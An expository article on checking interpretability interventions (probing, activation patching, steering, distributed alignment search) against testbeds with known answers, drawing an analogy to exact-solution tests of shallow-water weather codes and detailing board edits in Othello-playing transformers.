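# Synthetic environments with known state as tests of interventions on language models

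## Interventions on language models and the missing reference answer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers the network computes along the way. Much of their work relies on interventions, in which they change some of those numbers in the middle of a run and observe what happens to the output. The result is hard to judge for a model of ordinary text, because nobody has independent knowledge of what the changed output should have been. For a model of a board game, the rules determine the correct answer. Researchers can therefore use games, grid worlds and networks with a known program inside to check whether the result of an intervention is right, much as weather modellers check their code on idealised flows that they can solve exactly.

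### From text to activations

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, given the tokens so far. Most current models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes roughly as follows. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block processes each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector already there, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

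Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Every block reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so a change made to the stream at one layer reaches all the layers after it.

### Why reading a variable is not enough

To find out whether a model keeps track of grammatical number, researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the model's activations. A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the vector of activations and the researcher fits W and b to labelled examples. If the probe does well on new sentences, grammatical number is decodable from the activations, but the model may not use it.

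One reason is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained probes to predict those tags. Nothing in the model corresponds to the random tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have relied much more on memorisation. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and considering it can reverse a conclusion. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech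 accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave clearly better selectivity.

Another control is to probe an untrained network. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) compares trained networks with an untrained one of the same type, so that only the improvement over the untrained one counts as an effect of training. This control is still needed because, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probing and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks.

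A probe that passes both controls may still be reading information that the network doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the training pairs had singular subjects, so subject number could not help with the task. Yet in one architecture, a probe identified subject number 79.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a network trained on the same amount of unrestricted data and 50% for guessing. The pretrained word vectors the networks started from explain part of this result, but some of the effect remained when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch.

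In recent language models too, what a probe can read may differ from what determines the model's answer. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer read the correct answer on 73.9% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into learned features and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by their influence on whether the model answered "True" or "False". The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features from the overlap changed up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%. The researchers could not have distinguished the two groups from the probe's weights alone,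 so they had to intervene.

### Three ways to intervene

Write h(x) for the activations at some chosen place when the model processes input x, and x′ for a second input. Three interventions recur in this literature:

- Steering adds a fixed direction v with strength α: h(x) ← h(x) + αv.
- Activation patching replaces the activations with those from the other input: h(x) ← h(x′).
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) patches only within a learned subspace: h(x) ← h(x) − h(x)UᵀU + h(x′)UᵀU, where the rows of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

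Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and two internal numbers:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means "true". Inputs (1, 1) give 0.08 and every other pair gives a negative number, so the network computes "x₁ and x₂" correctly.

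We can test the hypothesis that h₁ stores the first input by running the network on (0, 1) and patching in the value of h₁ from a run on (1, 1). If the hypothesis holds, the patch is equivalent to switching the first input to true, so the answer should become "true and true", which is true. The internal numbers on (0, 1) are (−0.34, 0.94). On (1, 1) h₁ is 0.60, so the patch changes them to (0.60, 0.94). The output is then −0.26, which means "false", so the hypothesis fails.

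The only problem is that the network stores the first input along a slanted direction, u = (0.94, 0.34), instead of in a single number. The component along u is 0 in the run on (0, 1) and 1 in the run on (1, 1). Swapping only that component gives (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is the correct answer, "true". Nobody can find u by inspection in a large network, so DAS searches for it by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the subspace until the patched outputs agree with the hypothesis as often as possible.

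Steering by u with strength 1 also works on (0, 1), since it produces exactly the same numbers, but it fails on (1, 0). The first input is already true there, so setting it to true should change nothing and the answer should stay "false". Steering still adds u, which changes the internal numbers to (1.88, 0.68) and raises the output to 0.76, "true". A researcher who had tried only (0, 1) would have called the steering vector a success. The truth table for "and" reveals the error because it gives the right answer for every edit in advance.

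### Matching a network to a simpler program

Causal abstraction generalizes the reasoning in this example. A researcher writes down a simple causal model, such as a short program with named variables, and pairs each variable with some part of the network. The program is an abstraction of the network if changing a part of the network and translating the output into the program's terms gives the same result as making the matching change to the paired variable in the program. Real networks seldom meet this condition exactly, so Geiger and colleagues report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of patches for which the two results agree.

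The "correct" outputs in this score come from the program, which is the researcher's guess at how the network works. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. One program that solves this task perfectly computes the two equalities and compares them. Another stores the first object and leaves the rest to the final step. The two programs give the same output on every ordinary input but different outputs after a patch. DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 with the first program and at most 0.55 with the second, where chance is 0.50. This is good evidence for the first program.

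Good evidence is not always so easy to read. In a version of the language model BERT trained to judge inferences, they also found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". On closer inspection the matching subspace split almost perfectly into two separate records of which words were present. The score had been perfect, and the obvious description of the variable was still misleading. A high score can also come from the search itself: in a randomly initialised network with a very large hidden layer, DAS raised the accuracy above chance. (Patches can succeed for the wrong reason in trained models too.)

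A shared benchmark still depends on a hypothesis. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition, one part of which concerns causal variables. An entry in that part succeeds when intervening on the proposed variable has the same effect as intervening on the network component.

### What should "the subject is plural" produce?

For natural language one of the cleanest results concerns grammatical number. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, worked with BERT, which fills in a blanked-out word from the text on both sides of it instead of predicting the next one. A typical test sentence was "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". With a series of linear probes they found up to eight perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, … that separate singular subjects from plural ones. Their edit was

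h ← h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …),

where λⱼ is the component of h along bⱼ. With α = 1 this erases the components, and with α = 2 it flips them to their mirror image. The main results use α = 5, which puts the activations on the opposite side at four times their original distance.

Before the edit, BERT ranked the correct verb form above the wrong one in 91.7% of cases. After an edit to every position at layer 8, it ranked the wrong form higher in 84.6%. Editing only the subject's position had a much smaller effect, because other words in some sentences also carry the subject's number. These results are strong evidence that BERT uses these directions to choose between "is" and "are".

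The score measures only whether the edited model gives "are" more probability than "is". A model passes whether it gives "are" slightly more or nearly all the probability, and the score doesn't specify how much "were", "seemed" or "looked" should receive. Longer continuations can vary even more. A model edited to treat the subject as plural might continue "The author that the teachers admire" with "are happy", "have moved abroad" or "never answer letters", and no rule of English determines how probable each should be. Nothing outside the experiment determines how strong the edit should be, either. Hao and Linzen focused on α = 5 with eight directions because that setting had the largest effect. With a reference response, an output known in advance to be correct, they could have chosen the setting that came closest to it.

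One could run the model on "The authors that the teachers admire" and use those probabilities as the target. This is a sensible check, but the target then comes from the model under test and includes its mistakes. For the model, the plural sentence may also differ from the singular one in more than number, since writers may say different things about authors in general than about one author. It is also unclear what the right probabilities are when the text still contains "author" but the activations encode a plural.

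Researchers can at least check whether an edit damages the model. Hao and Linzen applied their edit to words that are neither nouns nor verbs and found that BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas editing eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, about 53 times higher. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses separately trained probes to check whether the intended property has changed while others have not. This gives some information about the activations, but it again relies on probes rather than on a rule for what the model should output.

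Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that patching and steering can show that an edit shifts a model's behaviour on average over a set of prompts. But they consider claims about what the model would have output on one particular prompt, under an edit nobody has made, largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, though they attribute this more to the field's loose vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

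### World models as a factoring

"World model" is a loosely defined term. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines it in a way that shows where a reference response would have to come from.

Let W be the world and obs the process that turns a state of the world into the network's input X. Cut the network at some layer, so that f₁ carries the input X to the activations Z and f₂ carries Z to the output Y. A world model is then a space M of simplified states, together with a function φ₁ from the world to M and a function g from the activations to M, such that

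g(f₁(obs(w))) = φ₁(w)

for every state w of the world, at least to a good approximation. In Othello, M would be the set of board positions and g a probe. Reading the board off the activations must give the same result as looking at the board. Both φ₁ and g have to come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand (linear ones, for instance, in the case of g), since with unlimited freedom some g would always succeed.

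Requiring a simple function does not rule out every trivial case. An equally simple function may be able to read the state directly from the input, in which case the network did not have to compute it. Counts of which words occur together, for example, already give a rough linear picture of some social and geographical facts. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model learned only if no such function exists on the input, and emergent only if no simple function recovers the state from the output either. The output condition excludes cases such as a network trained to report the sentiment of a review, which can hardly avoid representing sentiment.

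None of this connects the state to what the network does. The state might sit in a part of the activations that later layers ignore. To call a world model causal, Li and colleagues require a function φ₂ that predicts some aspect of the output from the state alone. If q extracts that aspect from the output, the condition is

q(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)),

and q must pick out something that varies from one input to the next. They suggest testing the equation on activations z that no real input produces, which is what an intervention supplies. If φ₂ determines the whole output, the world model is causally complete. They think a complete one is unlikely ever to turn up inside ChatGPT, and expect general-purpose systems to have at most local world models, which hold for some subset of situations.

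Their own example from natural text is a single neuron, found by other researchers in a network trained on Amazon reviews, whose activation tracked the writer's sentiment. Fixing it at zero produced negative reviews and fixing it at one produced positive reviews, as judged by human readers. People had to label the sentiment of both the original and the altered text, and φ₂ predicts only whether a review will sound positive. For Othello, φ₂ can be the rules of the game, which determine the legal moves in any position, including positions an experimenter has made up. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, use this difference directly by making the same edit in the model and in a simulator of its environment, then comparing the two outputs. The simulator has the same role as the high-level program in causal abstraction, except that it describes the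 environment, and its answers stay correct whether or not the network computes anything like it.

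## What exact solutions do for weather models, and what a counterpart would need

A weather model divides the globe into cells and advances the equations of fluid motion in short time steps, each of which adds a small error. In a real forecast, these errors mix with errors in the measured starting conditions and with the effects of everything the equations leave out. Modellers therefore first test a model on idealised flows with an analytic solution, an exact formula for the wind and pressure at every point. Any difference between the formula and the model's output then comes entirely from the code.

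### A flow that should never change

The standard collection of such tests comes from Williamson, Drake and colleagues (1991), in *A Standard Test Set for Numerical Approximations to the Shallow Water Equations*, which appeared in a journal in 1992. The shallow-water equations describe a thin layer of uniform fluid on a rotating sphere. They are much simpler than the equations for a full atmosphere but contain the main difficulties of horizontal motion around a globe. The suite has seven cases, and in the second the wind blows due east everywhere, fastest at the equator:

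u = u₀ cos θ, v = 0

gh = gh₀ − (aΩu₀ + u₀²/2) sin²θ

Here θ is latitude, u and v are the eastward and northward wind, h is the depth of the layer, g is gravity, a is the Earth's radius and Ω is its rate of rotation. Williamson and colleagues set u₀ to about 38.6 metres per second and h₀, the depth at the equator, to about 2,998 metres. With these values, the layer is about 1,093 metres deep at the poles.

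Such a slope pushes fluid towards the poles. The Earth's rotation deflects an eastward wind towards the equator, and so, more weakly, does the curvature of its path. The forces cancel if

(1/a) d(gh)/dθ = −2Ωu sin θ − (u²/a) tan θ.

With u = u₀ cos θ, the right-hand side becomes −(2Ωu₀ + u₀²/a) sin θ cos θ, and integrating from the equator gives the formula for gh above. Neither depth nor wind varies with longitude, so as much fluid leaves each region as enters it. The wind also does not accelerate, so the exact solution equals the initial state at all times, as Aechtner, Kevlahan and Dubos (2018) point out in *A conservative adaptive wavelet method for the shallow water equations*. If the computed depth at some point has changed by three metres after five days, the error there is three metres.

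The test's obvious weakness is that a program that did nothing would get a perfect score. Delestre, Lucas and colleagues (2016) make a related point in *SWASHES*, a library of analytic solutions for shallow-water codes. A run that starts from a steady state can show only that the code preserves that state. To show that the code can reach the steady state, the run has to start from a different one.

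### Reading the error

Williamson and colleagues ask for several summaries of the error. Two of them are

ℓ₂ = √( I[(h − h_T)²] / I[h_T²] )

ℓ∞ = max |h − h_T| / max |h_T|

where h_T is the true depth and I adds up a quantity over the whole sphere, weighted by area. The first measures the typical error and the second the worst error anywhere. They also ask modellers to repeat the run on three grids and estimate the rate of convergence. If the error falls by a factor of 2ᵖ whenever the spacing between grid points halves, the method has order p. A second-order method should thus cut the error to a quarter each time.

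A recent example shows why both summaries are useful. Gianchandani, Todorovic and Ravela (2026), in *Physics-Spawned Neural Integration of Rotating Shallow-Water Dynamics*, wrote the shallow-water equations as a neural network whose weights come directly from the equations, with no training. They ran the second case on four grids, with spacings from about 446 km to 56 km. The ℓ₂ error in depth fell from 1.2 × 10⁻³ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, about twentyfold, and the error in velocity fell about 36-fold. Second-order convergence would have reduced both errors 64-fold, so the effective orders were about 1.45 for depth and 1.74 for velocity. The worst error in depth barely changed between the two finest grids.

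Anyone looking only at the averages would have missed this. Poor training could not be the cause, because the network had learned nothing from data. Other researchers had already seen the same stall in codes that arrange their variables on the grid in the same way. The flow itself does not cause the stall. *Higher-order compatible finite element schemes for the nonlinear rotating shallow water equations* (2017) uses a different numerical method, and there quadrupling the number of cells cut the worst depth error from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵.

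A steady flow is a poor test of how well a code follows change. Until 2005 steady exact solutions were the only ones known for these equations on a sphere. Läuter, Handorf and Dethloff (2005), in *Unsteady analytical solutions of the spherical shallow water equations*, found unsteady ones by switching between fixed coordinates and coordinates that turn with the Earth. In one example the layer rotates like a solid body about a tilted axis, and seen from the turning Earth this axis itself circles the pole once a day. If the unit vector c(t) points along the axis, the wind at position x is

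u(x, t) = (u₀/a) c(t) × x,

and a matching formula gives the depth at every moment. A program that does nothing now fails.

Singh and Cotter (2026), in *Energy conserving compatible space—time FEM for deterministic and stochastic rotating shallow water*, used this flow to measure errors in space and time separately. Each halving of the grid spacing, with a fixed and very short time step, cut the depth error to a quarter, as did each halving of the time step on a fixed grid. Both results match the second-order accuracy of the method they were testing. If one of the rates had been too low, they would have known whether to inspect the spatial or the temporal part of the code.

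### Below the exact solutions

Exact solutions are rare, and the flows they describe are usually much simpler than weather. For their fourth case, Williamson and colleagues chose a more realistic flow, a low-pressure centre drifting along a jet stream. They then added the forces needed to make this flow an exact solution of the altered equations.

The sixth case, the Rossby–Haurwitz wave, has no known exact solution. In a simpler equation, this pattern of four large waves moves around the globe from west to east without changing shape. In the shallow-water equations it does not quite keep its shape, so modellers compare their results with a high-resolution run. Williamson and colleagues accept such a run as a reference only if at least one other numerical method reproduces it. Aechtner and colleagues took their reference from a separate model built on a different method. Singh and Cotter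 used the finest grid of their own code. Their comparison can show that the code's results converge as the grid is refined, but not whether they converge to the correct solution.

Two programs can agree closely and still share an error. In the fifth case, a wind blowing over an isolated mountain, Gianchandani and colleagues compared their network with an established shallow-water model. After 15 days, the surface heights differed by no more than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres anywhere. Over 50 days, however, potential enstrophy, a measure of swirling motion that stays constant under the exact equations, grew by about 2% in both programs because they use the same numerical scheme.

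In a full three-dimensional atmosphere, small differences between runs grow until the weather on any given day is different, so even a trusted run is of limited use as a reference over long periods. The Held–Suarez test, introduced in *A proposal for the intercomparison of the dynamical cores* (1994), therefore compares long-run statistics. It runs a climate model's dynamical core, the part that solves the equations of motion, with simple formulas in place of realistic heating and friction. Two very different cores produced very similar statistics, which is reassuring about both, but the test can't be used to check the weather on a single day.

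### Verification and validation

All of these tests are for verification, which means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation means checking that the model matches the real atmosphere. (Usage varies, and Delestre and colleagues call both validation.) An exact solution can help only with verification because it contains no observations.

Williamson's seventh case starts from real winds and pressures, including those of 21 December 1978, when a strong flow crossed the North Pole. The reference is a high-resolution run of the shallow-water equations, not the weather that followed. Williamson and colleagues warn that these equations may predict the atmosphere poorly, so a code could match the reference closely and still give a bad forecast. They describe good results on the suite as only a necessary condition, and a scheme that passes still has to perform well in a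 full atmospheric model.

The same distinction between verification and validation applies to interpretability. If a patching method produces the right moves in a model of Othello, that verifies the method in a case where the rules determine the correct answer. Tests on Othello cannot show whether the method also gives correct results in a model of English, which is a question of validation.

### Weather models that learned from data

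Many recent weather models are neural networks trained on past weather and contain no equations of motion. Their developers face a problem close to that of interpretability researchers, because the network forecasts well but nobody knows whether it has learned the physics. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested one such network, Pangu-Weather, by disturbing it in four ways for which the expected response was already known from theory and observation.

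They first had to make the undisturbed atmosphere stand still. Let N(x) be the network's forecast from state x and x̄ the average weather for the season. They computed

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f,

where f is an optional extra push. The bracket is the network's own drift away from the average, so with no disturbance and no push the state stays at x̄ forever. Whatever changes afterwards is a response to the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected local disturbances to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented this.

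That did not happen in any of the four experiments. The first experiment warmed the tropical atmosphere around 120°E by 0.1 °C a day. Theory from the 1960s to 1980s predicts winds converging along the equator, a gyre on each side of it, and waves spreading to higher latitudes. All of these appeared. The second experiment placed a trough of low pressure at the western end of the North Pacific storm track in winter. A surface storm formed to its east within two days, as real storms do there, and the same disturbance in summer produced a much weaker storm.

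The third experiment is the closest to an edit inside a language model. They changed one variable, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which lies about halfway up the atmosphere by mass. They lowered it by up to 100 metres in one region and left the wind as it was. Air should at first flow straight into the low, then turn as the Earth rotates until it blows around the low. After one hour the wind blew inwards at about 5 metres per second, and by six hours it ran nearly parallel to the contours. In the fourth experiment they added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic. Only those deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from the air, a disturbance that had previously grown into a strong storm quickly decayed.

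These results are good evidence that the network has learned more than how to match one weather map to the next, but the tests were loose. Hakim and Masanam describe the agreement with theory as "qualitatively, if not quantitatively" consistent, and they did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. They count six hours for the turning of the wind as consistent with a rotation timescale of about nine hours. A network whose winds were 20% too strong could probably have passed all four tests.

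In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) let four networks forecast freely for 30 days, long enough that the forecasts no longer matched the real weather. For the next 30 days, they overwrote one variable every six hours with its true value and measured whether the other variables became more accurate. Warm air takes up more room, which raises the pressure surfaces above it, and the slope of these surfaces drives the wind. A network that has learned this chain should therefore correct its winds when given only the true temperatures.

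Inserting true temperatures reduced the error in the east–west wind by 42.1% in Prithvi WxC, 38.6% in Aurora and 18.0% in FourCastNet V2, averaged over all pressure levels. The fourth network, GraphCast, improved at middle latitudes but got worse near the equator. When Diggikar and colleagues inserted temperatures at all 37 of its levels, it broke down, producing winds of almost 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole. Leaving out the top 11 levels prevented this. The failure began near a point where GraphCast's grid has a known weakness, but they could not establish the cause.

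The percentages show that Aurora did better than FourCastNet V2, but not whether 38.6% is close to the best possible, because no theory gives the size of the improvement a perfect network should show. The "true" fields are also partly a model's estimate, since they come from reanalyses, which are records of past weather that blend observations with a physics-based model.

Aurora's wind also improved most near the equator, where the classical balance between wind and pressure is weakest. Diggikar and colleagues take the tropical improvements as support for a 1969 conjecture by Jule Charney and colleagues that temperatures over time determine the wind at all latitudes. They may be right, but with an exact solution they could have compared the recovered wind with the wind that the equations imply, instead of choosing between two expectations.

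Physical laws can also supply part of an answer. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) checks, among other things, whether learned weather models keep the total mass of dry air constant during a forecast, as they should. If the mass drifts, the forecast contains an error, but a forecast can conserve mass perfectly and still put a storm in the wrong country. Like the other references for learned models, this check is weaker than an exact solution.

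### What a language-model counterpart would need

A counterpart for language models would first need an answer that researchers can work out without consulting the model under test. The rules of Othello provide one. For the edits to grammatical number in BERT, English provides only part of the answer. Filling in the rest with BERT's own probabilities for a plural sentence is like checking a weather model against its own run on the finest grid.

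The answer should also allow a graded error. If the correct probabilities for the next token are p₁, p₂, … and the edited model gives q₁, q₂, …, then

½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

is 0 for a perfect edit and 1 when the two share no possible token. This could serve as the counterpart of ℓ₂, and the worst result over many edits as the counterpart of ℓ∞. It requires exact probabilities, though, and the rules of a game usually supply only a list of legal moves. Convergence is harder to imitate. Researchers can enlarge a network, train it for longer or edit a larger subspace, but no theory tells them how fast the error should fall as they do so. They therefore lack the warning that Gianchandani and colleagues got from seeing 1.45 where they might have hoped for 2.

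When an edit fails, researchers should be able to find out why. A wrong move after an edit to an Othello model may mean that the probe found the wrong direction, that the model ignores the variable, that the edit was too strong, or that the model plays badly in that position anyway. Researchers can tell from the rules of the game that the move is wrong, but they need to know something about the network itself to tell which explanation is correct. Diggikar and colleagues were in the same position with GraphCast. This is why knowing the board alone is less useful than having an exact solution for a weather code.

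Finally, the test must be relevant to the real target, which is easier to arrange for weather models. Modellers can build a forecasting model around the same numerical scheme that they ran on the test flow, so a fault found in the scheme is also a fault in the forecasting model. Interpretability researchers instead apply the tested method to a different network, trained on different data. If a method fails on a simple network with a known answer, there is good reason to doubt it elsewhere, but success carries over only if the two networks are alike in whatever makes the method work.

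No existing testbed meets all four needs, and they differ mainly in which part of the truth is available.

| What researchers know | Testbeds | What a correct edit should produce | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the environment | Board games, mazes, simulated robots | Moves or outcomes that fit the edited state | How the network stores and uses the state |
| The state of an optimal predictor | Sequences from a simple random process | Exact probabilities for the next symbol | Whether the network tracks the same state |
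| The network's mechanism | Compiled transformers, networks trained to contain a chosen circuit | The known program's output after the same change | Whether networks trained on text work similarly |
| The network's features | Artificial activations built from a known list of directions | A change in the chosen feature and no other | Whether real activations have this structure |
| One added pathway | Pretrained language models with a planted pathway | The output of the added computation | How the rest of the model works |

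The second row is closest to an analytic solution, because the process that generates the sequences determines the probability of every possible next symbol, but its sequences are very unlike English. A planted pathway is part of a real language model and is more like Williamson's fourth case, in which researchers choose the answer first and then alter the system to make it correct. The answer is exact for the part they added, but the rest of the model remains unsolved.

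## Editing the board inside Othello models

Othello is the best-known case for checking an edit against a known state. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of moves. They could read the position of the discs from its activations, so they edited the activations to represent a different position and tested whether the predicted moves changed to match. Most later experiments change only one part of this design.

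### The game and the training data

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Columns run from a to h and rows from 1 to 8, with row 1 at the top. White starts with discs on d4 and e5, Black on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps a line of enemy discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

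These rules make the position awkward to infer from a list of moves. The list shows directly which squares are occupied, since discs never leave the board. But a disc can change colour many times, and a single move can flip a disc six squares away.

Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and trained a model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next token in each game. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre four, and its training data contains no description of the board, the colours or the flips. The model has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy had an error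 rate of 0.02%.

Random play also lets the best prediction be calculated exactly. If a position has N legal moves and each is equally likely, the best prediction gives each one probability 1/N and every other square 0. This can't be done for a model trained on championship games, because nobody knows how often experts would choose each move.

Li and colleagues' description of their sampling method leaves some doubt about this. They write that they sampled uniformly from the ends of the game tree, which, taken literally, would favour moves that leave more possible continuations. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, checked a similar collection of random games. They tested the five-move openings that were common enough and found no clear departure from equal probability in the moves that followed any of them.

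### Scoring an edit by the rules

Suppose Black opens at d3. The new disc traps White's disc on d4 against Black's disc on d5, so d4 turns black. White now has only the disc on e5 and may play c3, c5 or e3. A perfect model gives each of these moves a probability of 1/3. (Li and colleagues set out the starting discs in mirror image, so d3 is not an opening move in their version.)

An edit then takes four steps:

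1. Train a probe on many games to report from the activations what is on each square. In this position it should report a black disc on d4.
2. Choose a change to the board, in this case switching d4 from black to white.
3. Change the activations at the latest move so that they encode the new board.
4. Let the model finish its run, and compare the moves it predicts with the legal moves on the edited board.

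On the edited board, White's new disc on d4 can trap the black discs on d3, d5 and e4, which makes d2, d6 and f4 legal. White can still play c5 and e3, but not c3, because d4 no longer holds a black disc.

| | c3 | c5 | d2 | d6 | e3 | f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability before the edit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Correct probability after the edit | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

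No game can reach this edited board, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white, but the rules still apply to it.

If an edit has no effect, the model still predicts c3, c5 and e3. It omits d2, d6 and f4, which are legal on the edited board, and includes c3, which is not, so it makes four errors. Researchers report this "null intervention" beside their results because flipping one disc often leaves most of the legal moves unchanged, and the model predicts those correctly even when the edit has no effect.

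The number of errors depends on which squares are treated as predicted moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) includes every square with a probability above 1%, which gives the four errors above. Li and colleagues take the model's N highest-ranked squares, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Every missed move then comes with exactly one extra move, so each miss adds two to the count. In the example N is 5, so the unedited model's top five include two squares to which it gives almost no probability. The total is two, four or six, depending on which two those are.

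Neither method checks whether the probabilities are right. An edited model that gave c5 a probability of 90% and the other four legal moves 2.5% each would have no errors under either method. Its graded error from the previous section, half the sum of the absolute differences, would be 0.7, compared with 0.6 for leaving the model unedited. With random play, researchers could calculate this error exactly, but the main results for Othello edits are error counts.

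### From gradient descent to adding a direction

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which misread at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error rate of 1.7% in the seventh layer against about 26% for the untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly, which meant that they had no single direction to add. They instead ran gradient descent on the activations while keeping the probe fixed:

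x ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board. They did this only at the latest move, starting at layer 4 and repeating it after every later layer. A single edit would not have lasted. In one example the very next layer changed the edited disc back to its old colour, and the model stopped correcting it only after several more edits.

"Emergent World Representations" reports tests of 1,000 edits to boards that a game could reach and 1,000 to boards that no game could reach. On the reachable boards, the model made an average of 0.12 errors after the edit, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unedited. On the unreachable boards, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Since errors come in pairs, at most 6% of the reachable cases and 3% of the unreachable ones contained an error. The unreachable boards are the more convincing test because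 they never appeared in training. The model probably could not predict the right moves there unless its later layers work out legality from the discs encoded in the activations.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the apparent nonlinearity came from the choice of labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues therefore labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view.

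Suppose, as a simplified case, that the activations contain a number m for d4, equal to +1 if the disc there is "mine" (belongs to the player to move) and −1 if it is "yours" (belongs to the opponent). While a black disc stays there, m is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe for "black" therefore cannot use m, because both values occur under the same label. A nonlinear probe can combine m with the side to move to recover the colour. Linear probes on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy with the mine/yours labels, compared with about 75% with the black/white labels.

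Some of that accuracy can be reached from the list of moves with very little computation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared probes with a baseline that predicts the board without computing any flips. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the baseline scored 0.803 and the probe 0.986. The moves determine the board, so a perfect score is possible, and the probe closed about 93% of the gap between the baseline and that score. For black and white labels, the linear probe did no better than the baseline.

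The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues steered the model by adding the probe's direction for the desired state at every layer. Over 1,000 cases, this gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.723 for the null intervention, and worked about as well as gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction to erase discs left an average of 0.02 errors. They also found directions for "this disc has just flipped" and subtracted one of them to make the model behave as if the flip had not happened. This had a clear but much less complete effect, reducing errors from 1.686 to 0.486.

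Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used the same labels and tested at which layers an edit works. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the model on the second move, and changed the activations at one layer to encode the board that would have followed the first. Then they compared the output scores with the model's scores after the first move. Edits in the middle layers made the two sets of scores similar, especially early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, even though linear probes decoded the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

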